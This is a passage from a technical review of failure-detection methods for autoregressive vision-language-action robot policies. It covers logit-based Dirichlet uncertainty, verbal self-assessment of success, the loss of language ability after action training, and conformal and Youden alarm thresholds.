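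Even a proper disagreement score would measure only one kind of ignorance, sensitivity to wording. A policy that ignores the instruction and goes to a memorised location would give the same action for all 20 wordings. Römer and colleagues also altered the wording, but compared two policies on the same instruction each time. Disagreement between the policies rose as the instructions moved further from the original and success fell, so it tracked unfamiliar wording more directly.

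### Dirichlet estimates from the logits

All the methods so far need either extra computation or access to something besides the current output. Logits-induced Token Uncertainty is meant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. Karli and colleagues used it to compute two of the four numbers that INSIGHT uses for each token.

The method takes the $K$ largest logits for a token and treats them as amounts of evidence, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, with a total of $\alpha_0$. These define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. A large total gives a narrow distribution and a small total gives a wide one. The average probability of candidate $k$ is $\bar{p}_k = \alpha_k / \alpha_0$, and the two uncertainties are

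$$\text{AU} = \psi(\alpha_0 + 1) - \sum_k \bar{p}_k\, \psi(\alpha_k + 1), \qquad \text{EU} = \frac{K}{K + \alpha_0}$$

AU is the average entropy of the probability distributions drawn from the Dirichlet. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. EU is meant to measure the model's ignorance, and it falls as the total evidence grows.

The argument for the method is that softmax discards the absolute size of the logits. Logits of 10 and 8 for a token's two main candidates give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, although the network may have responded much more strongly to the input in the first case.

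The weak point is the assumption that a logit is an amount of evidence. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and the training loss depends only on them, so the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. In the next table, the logits serve directly as the evidence.

| Five largest logits | Highest probability | Token entropy (nats) | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
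| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.143 |
| 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.57 | 0.059 |

Two policies with these logits would behave identically and have the same training loss, but the epistemic estimate for one is more than twice that for the other. AU is also about three times the token entropy, because the method divides the logits by their sum instead of applying softmax. This gives the top candidate an average probability of 0.33, while the policy gives it 0.86.

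The estimate could still be useful within one policy if that policy's logits are larger in familiar situations, which has to be tested for each model. INSIGHT's network combines the two Dirichlet estimates with entropy and negative log-probability, so its good results can't be credited to the Dirichlet estimates alone. Römer and colleagues classify Dirichlet evidence, entropy and perplexity as methods that mainly measure aleatoric uncertainty.

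### Choosing a method for a compute budget

| Extra computation | Method | Tested as a failure signal on an autoregressive VLA? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Variance computed from the token bins | No |
| Almost none | Difference between overlapping chunks | Yes, on pi0-FAST |
| Almost none | Dirichlet estimates | Only combined with other features, on pi0-FAST |
| Small | Distance from the demonstrations in feature space | Only with labelled failures |
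| About 20–50% more time | Two policies, or one policy and an altered copy | No, only on policies with continuous actions |
| About 120% more time | Ten samples | Yes, on OpenVLA and pi0-FAST |
| 20 extra predictions per reading | Reworded instructions | For calibration before the first movement, on four models |
| One extra model's memory and training per member | Deep ensemble | No |

*SAFE* and Römer and colleagues measured these times on their own models, and an autoregressive policy with 7 billion parameters could be slower.

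A robot that can't spare any time should use the overlap between action chunks if its policy predicts them. For OpenVLA, the variance of the gripper token is the obvious first signal to try. If the robot can run at half speed, drawing ten samples is the best-tested choice, but a detector trained on labelled failures did better on OpenVLA and needs almost no extra computation. Reworded instructions are best used before the robot starts moving, because twenty OpenVLA predictions in a row would take a little over three seconds. That wait is acceptable once per task but far too long at every step.

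The largest gap is that no published study appears to have computed mutual information from the action-token distributions of several autoregressive VLAs and tested whether it predicts failure. Adapters make this experiment practical. An engineer could fine-tune five adapters on the same LIBERO demonstrations in different random orders, let one control the robot and use the others to score its tokens. The usual 500 rollouts on LIBERO-10 would supply enough OpenVLA failures to compare mutual information with token entropy and a score based on ten samples, provided that all three use the same cut-off for rollout length.

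## Asking the model in words whether it will succeed

Token entropy, repeated samples and ensembles all measure uncertainty about the robot's next action, and an engineer has to infer from that whether the task will succeed. Autoregressive VLAs start out as vision-language models that can answer questions about images, so it might be simpler to ask the policy directly. The engineer would give it the current camera image and a question such as "The task is to put the bowl on the plate. Will this attempt succeed?"

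There are two ways to read the answer. The model can write its confidence as text, such as "70%", which researchers call verbalized confidence. Or the engineer can ignore the text and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer:

$$c = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.30, "no" has 0.10 and other words share the rest, $c$ is 0.75.

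Asking the model whether it will succeed is appealing because the question is about the task. After a missed grasp, a policy may assign high probability to moving toward the plate, but the image shows an empty gripper, so the right answer is "no". The second method needs only one token, so it should take no longer than predicting an action.

### Stated confidence in language models

According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026), Kadavath et al. (2022) and Lin et al. (2022) showed that language models can express calibrated confidence with suitable prompts. Kadavath et al. asked the model a multiple-choice question about its own answer, while Lin et al. had the model write its confidence in words. Tian et al. (2023) found that asking for a probability gives meaningful estimates, even if the model's internal probabilities are hidden.

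The best models can now judge well whether their answers are right. In a test published in July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 0.827 would have scored 0.143. Its stated probabilities therefore helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and stating 25% every time.

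Robot policies use much smaller models, which are bad at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The models inside OpenVLA and pi0-FAST are in this size range. The entropy of the output probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers much better than the stated confidence did, which favours comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" over asking for a percentage.

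Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. If the same is true of robot tasks, stated confidence would change too little when the success rate changes, as OpenVLA's token confidence already does.

### What action training does to language ability

Zollo and Zemel concluded that current VLAs can't be expected to answer questions about their confidence, because they lack the flexible text interface of a language model. The training loss covers only the action tokens, so training can ruin the model's answers to questions without raising the loss.

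Three studies measured the damage from training by giving the same tests to a vision-language model and to the policy trained from it. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu et al., 2025) compared OpenVLA with its base model, Prismatic. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud et al., 2026) compared pi0-FAST and pi0.5 with their base model, PaliGemma. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-VL before and after training on robot data alone.

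| Policy | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Reading text in images (TextVQA) | 42.5 | 0 |
| OpenVLA | Multiple-choice questions about images (MMStar) | 38.8 | 0 |
| pi0-FAST | General questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 53.8 | 9.9 |
| pi0-FAST | Questions about the state of objects in a robot's surroundings | 44.4 | 15.5 |
| pi0.5 | The same questions about object states | 44.4 | 8.8 |
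| Qwen3-VL after robot training | Yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture (POPE) | 88.87 | 0.04 |

The object-state questions are the most similar to a question about success, because both require the model to recognise things like whether a drawer is open or a bowl has moved.

The zeros suggest that the models have stopped producing usable answers, since guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions and about 25% on questions with four options. Some of the models' knowledge may therefore survive. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that OpenVLA could still recognise colours as well as its base model, probably because colours are useful for controlling a robot, but had lost much of its ability to recognise traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols.

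Comparing "yes" with "no" avoids the need for readable text, but it doesn't solve the problem. Training on action tokens lowers the probability of every other token, including these two. The formula for $c$ still gives a number when both probabilities are close to zero, but nothing in the training keeps their ratio meaningful.

The policy's internal features contain information about success. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 1,400 successful and failed LIBERO-Goal trajectories to predict a target that stayed at 0 throughout failed trajectories and rose towards 1 as successful ones neared their end. The best probe on OpenVLA's features explained 76% of the variation in this target on new trajectories of familiar tasks, and 55% on unfamiliar tasks. Much of this information probably comes from the image, because DINOv2,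 a general image model not trained to control robots, reached 69% and 51%. A trained probe can extract the information, but the policy's answers to questions may not reflect it.

### Keeping the ability to answer

The most common remedy is co-training, which mixes ordinary questions about images into the robot data, but its results are uneven. Yu and colleagues mixed the two equally and still saw language ability collapse. pi0.5 was also co-trained, but it scored only 10.0 on TextVQA in Hancock and colleagues' tests. MolmoAct scored 57.5 on that test but only 1.2 on MMStar. A policy that scores well on one language test may therefore still be unable to answer a yes-or-no question about its task.

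Changing fewer weights seems to preserve language ability better. Hancock and colleagues froze the weights of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and trained only low-rank adapters on robot data. They wrote the actions as ordinary text, such as a distance in centimetres. The model's TextVQA score fell only from 68.9 to 64.9. A second version with special action tokens scored 64.2, so action tokens don't have to destroy language ability. The text version was slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each round of actions.

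Other methods protect the backbone, the vision-language model inside the policy, from the action training:

- **Blocking gradients.** Some policies have a separate module that generates the actions. Engineers can stop that module's training signal from changing the backbone. This doesn't apply to OpenVLA, whose backbone outputs the action tokens itself.
- **Keeping a frozen copy.** Yu and colleagues run an unchanged copy of the model beside the trained one, which can use the copy's features. An engineer could put the question to the copy, but that would be asking a separate model, and the copy would have no access to the policy's own uncertainty.
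- **Merging weights afterwards.** Aissi and colleagues combined the weights of the policy and its base model. For pi0-FAST, this raised the object-state score from 15.5 to 29.7 but lowered average success on three LIBERO suites from 80% to 71%. For pi0.5, success barely changed. They suggest that pi0-FAST is harder to repair because it uses the same output layer for words and actions.

A policy that keeps its language ability may still not be a good judge of its own work. Hancock and colleagues used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide after each round of actions whether the robot should retry a step or move on. They list training the base model to make this decision as future work.

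### The nearest evidence

No one appears to have published a test that compares an action-token VLA's stated chance of success with its rollout outcomes. The closest work is *Uncertainty in Action* (2025), which describes itself as the first systematic study of eliciting confidence from embodied agents. Its prompting methods improved calibration and failure prediction on open-ended tasks, but the agents weren't VLAs that output action tokens.

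*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 vision-language models judge recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. Judging a recording is easier than forecasting. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, about the size of the models inside VLAs, scored 0.53, 0.65 and 0.69. So even before action training, a model of this size would probably be a mediocre judge.

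The errors also matter for a robot that has to notice a missed grasp. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on physical contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to predict success. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specially trained failure detectors with their base models, and all five did worse.

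Reading the model's probabilities instead of its text can rank attempts much better. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL a video with the statement that the robot completes the task, and measured the probability of the answer "True". Their method, *TOPReward*, combines this with a comparison of "yes" and "no" as answers to a second question. On 279 attempts by low-cost robot arms, 129 of which failed, the 8-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.939. A method that asked the same model to write progress scores as numbers reached 0.728.

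The probabilities ranked attempts well but were far from calibrated. On 150 successful attempts, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68, or a probability of about 0.19, which would be much too low as a forecast of success. The results also depended on the prompt format and the answer word. Chen and colleagues picked "True" because it separated successes from failures most clearly, so the AUROC may be too high if they chose it using the test attempts.

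Another option is to train a separate, non-language output to predict success. *π*0.6* (2025) pairs its policy with a smaller model of 670 million parameters, which learns from rollout outcomes to predict how many steps remain until success. *SEES* (2026) leaves the policy's weights frozen and adds an output that estimates whether the current subtask is complete. The robot moves on when this estimate stays at 0.95 or above for three steps in a row. An audit favoured this output over the alternatives, although *SEES* cautions that the result doesn't establish general limits of vision-language models as monitors. Both designs are closer to the predictors trained on token probabilities than to asking the model a question.

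### A fair test

An engineer could run the missing experiment with existing models, without using a real robot:

1. **Collect the rollouts.** Run OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 for 500 rollouts and save the images, token probabilities and outcomes. About half will fail, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 will be about 0.026.
2. **Choose when to ask.** Use the first image and the images at steps 100 and 200, and compare only rollouts that are still running at each step. A poor result on the first image alone would not settle the matter.
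3. **Ask before and after action training.** Give the same images and questions to Prismatic, to the general OpenVLA model and to the version fine-tuned on LIBERO. Record $c$ and also the sum $p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}$. If the sum is close to zero, the model isn't really answering.
4. **Include questions with known answers.** The simulator can check the answer to "Is the robot holding the bowl?" A model that fails on this question is unlikely to forecast the outcome.
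5. **Reword the question.** Use about ten wordings, with half asking whether the attempt will fail. (The earlier method of rewording changed the robot's instruction instead.) Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 whatever the question. Its chance of success is 0.9 under the first kind of question and 0.1 under the second, so the average is an uninformative 0.5.
6. **Compare with simpler forecasts.** Compute each task's success rate from a separate set of rollouts and check whether the answers have a lower Brier score. Then compare their AUROC, task by task, with token entropy over a sliding window and with the variance of the gripper token. If the answers go through Platt scaling, the token scores should too, with the same labelled rollouts.

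Asking before and after training helps to explain a poor result:

| Prismatic's answers | Fine-tuned OpenVLA's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | At chance | Action training removed the ability to answer |
| At chance | At chance | The question is too hard for this model with a single image |
| At chance | Better than chance | Robot training taught the model something about these tasks |
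| Better than chance | Better than chance | The ability survived, and the comparison with token scores decides whether it is useful |

Even if the model's answers predict failure no better than token scores do, they may detect different failures, so combining the two could still help. One could test this by training one small predictor on the token probabilities and another on the probabilities plus the answers, then comparing how well they detect failures, starting with missed grasps.

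## Setting an alarm threshold on a token score

A monitor outputs a number, but the robot must either continue or stop, so someone has to choose the score that triggers the alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more successful runs. Engineers usually set the threshold by comparing labelled failures and successes, or by using successes alone.

### Youden's index

Suppose a policy succeeds 19 times and fails 10 times, and each rollout's score is its highest average entropy over a sliding window. These are the invented scores in nats, sorted:

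- Successes: 0.31, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.43, 0.45, 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.57, 0.60, 0.64, 0.71, 0.83, 1.10
- Failures: 0.20, 0.22, 0.39, 0.47, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.90, 0.95, 1.30

Youden's index is the share of failures above a threshold $\gamma$ (the true positive rate, TPR) minus the share of successes above it (the false positive rate, FPR):

$$J(\gamma) = \text{TPR}(\gamma) - \text{FPR}(\gamma)$$

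The engineer computes $J$ for every possible threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest $J$. Here the best threshold is 0.64, which flags 5 of the 10 failures and 3 of the 19 successes, so $J$ is 0.34. With so few rollouts, which threshold comes out best depends partly on luck. Tang and colleagues therefore chose theirs on half of the rollouts and kept it fixed for the other half.

Youden's index takes no account of how common failures are or what each mistake costs. If a share $\pi$ of rollouts fail, the expected cost per rollout is

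$$\pi\, C_{\text{miss}}\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\, C_{\text{false}}\,\text{FPR}$$

Minimising this cost is the same as maximising $J$ only if $\pi\, C_{\text{miss}} = (1-\pi)\, C_{\text{false}}$. For a policy that fails 3% of the time, Youden's index weights a missed failure about 32 times as heavily as a false alarm. That weight might be reasonable for a robot that handles glassware, but it is too high for one that sorts towels.

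### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successes alone and bounds the false-alarm rate at a chosen level $\alpha$:

1. Collect $n$ successful rollouts, called the calibration set.
2. Score each one by its highest value over the whole rollout, because a single crossing is enough to set off the alarm.
3. Sort the scores and use the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest, as the threshold.
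4. Raise an alarm in a new rollout as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

With 19 successes and a 10% bound, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th-lowest score, 0.83. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The argument works for any score distribution.

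It requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 20 rollouts wouldn't change their joint probability. Running the same policy on the same mix of tasks in the same conditions roughly satisfies this.

With only 19 calibration scores, a 1% bound would require the score at rank 20, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds. A 1% bound needs at least 99 successes. The 10% bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 19 successes, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 20%. Skipping the correction for sample size makes the bound only approximate, as *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) acknowledges about its own threshold.

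*SAFE* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* use a threshold that varies over time. They average the scores of successful rollouts at each step, then add a margin chosen so that a share $1-\alpha$ of successful rollouts never exceed the threshold. This could help with token entropy, which may be high when the arm moves through free air and low at a grasp, but only if rollouts reach the grasp at similar steps.

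### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits alarms on successful rollouts but does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. In the example, the threshold of 0.83 catches only 3 of the 10 failures. A monitor that flagged 10% of rollouts at random would also satisfy the bound.

The number of failures caught depends on how well the score ranks failed rollouts above successful ones. The table shows the estimated share of failures caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, based on AUROCs from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' tests on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks. The estimates assume that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

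| Score | AUROC | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, best static token score | 0.558 | 14% |
| OpenVLA, predictor trained on token probabilities | 0.727 | 33% |
| pi0-FAST, predictor trained on token probabilities | 0.834 | 54% |

Bounding both kinds of error requires labelled failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* does this with Learn-then-Test. For each candidate threshold, the method tests whether the calibration rollouts give strong enough evidence that the false-alarm rate is below one limit and the share of failures not caught in time is below another. If no threshold passes both tests, the method abstains, which is useful when the score is weak. Learn-then-Test also needs more data. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, there would still be a $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%, chance that none of 19 successful rollouts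 set off an alarm. Ruling out a 10% rate at the usual 5% significance level takes at least 29 successes without an alarm.

### When the conditions change

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons why exchangeability does not hold on real robots. Readings close together in time are correlated, hardware wears out, sensors drift, and operators change their behaviour.

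A threshold may also fail to hold on new tasks. *SAFE* set its thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on unseen ones. The false-alarm rate of its trained detectors was close to the intended limit on two of five benchmarks, OpenVLA on LIBERO and pi0 on SimplerEnv, and above it on the other three, including the real Franka arm. None of the baselines, including the token scores, stayed within the limit on every benchmark. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* found that its detector's scores on successful rollouts were similar for seen and unseen tasks, so thresholds may transfer better for some scores than for others.

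Even when the bound on the false-alarm rate holds, it applies to the average over tasks. A 10% false-alarm rate over ten equally common tasks could mean no false alarms on nine of them and an alarm on every successful run of the tenth.

### INSIGHT's conformal baselines

Karli and colleagues used conformal prediction to limit missed requests for help instead of false alarms. They set thresholds on pi0-FAST's entropy and perplexity that should miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help. The table compares these thresholds with INSIGHT's trained classifier on familiar tasks. The last two rows follow from the share of steps that needed help, about 27%.

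| Method | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | 0.818 | 0.323 | 0.484 |
| Perplexity threshold | 0.813 | 0.311 | 0.457 |
| Classifier trained on step labels | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.887 |
| Ask for help at every step | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Never ask for help | 0 | – | 0.73 |

Both thresholds met the target of missing fewer than 20% of the steps where the robot needed help. But the entropy threshold did so by flagging about 64% of the steps where the robot needed no help, compared with about 7% for the classifier. The entropy threshold's precision is barely better than asking for help at every step. Moving the threshold can only trade missed steps for false alarms, or the reverse.

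Entropy did better at predicting the outcome of whole rollouts. Karli and colleagues also set a threshold using each rollout's highest uncertainty and its final outcome. On familiar tasks, the threshold caught 77% of failures, and 68% of the rollouts it flagged failed. Its accuracy was 0.738, compared with 0.756 and 0.812 for the two versions of the classifier. The familiar rollouts cover only four tasks, so some of this performance may come from recognising the harder tasks.

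Karli and colleagues measured alarm timing for this second entropy threshold, in rollouts of about 15 steps:

| Method | First request in a failed rollout | Requests per failed rollout | Requests per successful rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold, rollout labels | Step 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| Classifier, step labels | Step 5.6 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| Classifier, rollout labels | Step 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.12 |

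The entropy threshold triggered help requests later than one classifier and earlier than the other. But its first request came nearly halfway through a failed rollout, and the study doesn't test whether help at that point would have saved the task. The timing results also show only 1.7 requests per failed rollout, far fewer than the threshold's reported recall of 0.76 on step labels would require. The two results probably come from different threshold settings.

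The guarantee no longer applied when Karli and colleagues moved the objects and introduced new ones. The entropy threshold set on step labels missed 25% of the steps that needed help, above the 20% limit. Its F1 was 0.562, slightly higher than the classifier's 0.532, but asking for help at every step would have given an F1 of about 0.60. The same threshold flagged every rollout, so its rollout-level accuracy of 0.631 was the failure rate.

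### ReconVLA

ReconVLA appears to apply conformal prediction directly to action tokens. Chen (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Guided and Failure-Aware Vision-Language-Action Model Control Framework for Robotics*, a master's thesis, describes the method as working on the "action token outputs" of pretrained policies. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, the paper that followed, used the name ReconVLA until a revision in October 2026. The details show that the method doesn't use token probabilities:

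1. Sample actions from the policy at moments in recorded demonstrations, and measure the distance $d$ between each sampled action and the demonstrator's.
2. Train a small network to predict a high quantile of $d$, such as the 90th percentile, from the policy's internal features and the sampled action.
3. On held-out demonstrations, compute how far the true distances exceed the predictions, and use conformal prediction to find a correction $q$.
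4. While the robot works, sample ten candidate actions, compute the predicted distance plus $q$ for each, and execute the action with the lowest total.

The "prediction set" is therefore a range of distances from zero to an upper bound, not a set of tokens or task outcomes. A small bound means the action is probably close to what one demonstrator did, but a good alternative route can be far from that demonstration. In Lyu and colleagues' data, demonstrators differed from each other by 0.272 on average, more than the policy differed from the demonstrator (0.158).

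The conformal step also doesn't affect which action the robot takes, because it adds the same $q$ to all ten candidates. It makes the bound only slightly more accurate, raising coverage at the 90% level from 89.4% to 90.0%. Lyu and colleagues note that the guarantee covers a single sampled action, but not an action selected from ten candidates or a whole rollout.

The method was tested on pi0, a flow-matching policy with no action-token probabilities. The study's other policy, OpenVLA-OFT, gives the same action every time, so there were no candidates to choose between.

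Lyu and colleagues did measure the gains against task outcomes. Choosing among ten actions raised pi0's success on LIBERO-Object from 56% to 73%. On a real UR5 arm, they ran two tasks under four conditions, such as changed lighting or a cluttered table, with 15 trials each:

| Rule for choosing the action | Successes in 120 real-robot trials |
|---|---|
| Execute the first sample | 67 |
| Average ten samples | 82 |
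| Lowest predicted distance | 88 |

Most of the gain over the default came from averaging, which needs neither a trained network nor a calibration set. The further gain of six successes is within sampling error. Drawing ten samples also raised the time per prediction from 121 to 231 milliseconds.

The predicted distance was a moderate failure signal. On 80 real-robot rollouts, half of them failures, its AUROC was 0.759, while a separate monitor of how unusual the robot's state was reached 0.912. When Lyu and colleagues put the target object out of reach, the state monitor stopped the arm before its safety system did in 16 of 20 trials. Every trial was bound to fail, so this test doesn't measure false alarms. The state monitor's threshold came from validation rollouts and has no conformal guarantee.

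### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of failures and flags 10% of successes. Under the bell-curve assumption, this requires an AUROC of about 0.90, which is better than any token-based result on unseen tasks in the earlier table. Over 1,000 rollouts, it would give these results:

| Failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
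|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 3% | 21 | 97 | 18% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

OpenVLA fails about half of its LIBERO-10 rollouts, so a monitor's alarms there would usually be correct. Bu and colleagues' UniVLA fails about 3% of its LIBERO-Spatial rollouts, and more than four in five of the same monitor's alarms there would be false. An operator who has to check every alarm might soon start to ignore them.

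At a 3% failure rate, a monitor that catches 70% of failures must flag only about 2% of successes for half of its alarms to be real. Using conformal calibration to bound the share of successes flagged at 2% requires at least 49 successful calibration runs, and the higher threshold would catch fewer failures.

### What an evaluator should ask for

- **The failure rate in the test and in use.** *SAFE*'s Franka data has equal numbers of successes and failures for every task, and so do Lyu and colleagues' 80 rollouts. Precision or accuracy on such data doesn't apply to a policy that rarely fails. The shares of failures and successes flagged are more useful, because anyone can recalculate the table above from them.
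- **The length of every rollout.** The evaluator needs these to check that long failures haven't inflated the results. Length also affects calibration, because LIBERO stops at the moment of success but a real robot may keep going. If a score were pure noise, a 10% false-alarm rate over 286 steps would become about 17% over 520.
- **Results on tasks absent from calibration.** These should include the false-alarm rate for each task.
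- **A comparison with the base rate.** The monitor should beat flagging every rollout, flagging none, and flagging the same share at random.
- **Real-robot rollouts, with the number of successes used for calibration.** With 12 successes, the lowest false-alarm bound that conformal prediction can offer is 1/13, or 7.7%. The evaluator should also ask how long before each failure the alarm sounded, and whether stopping at that moment would have prevented it.
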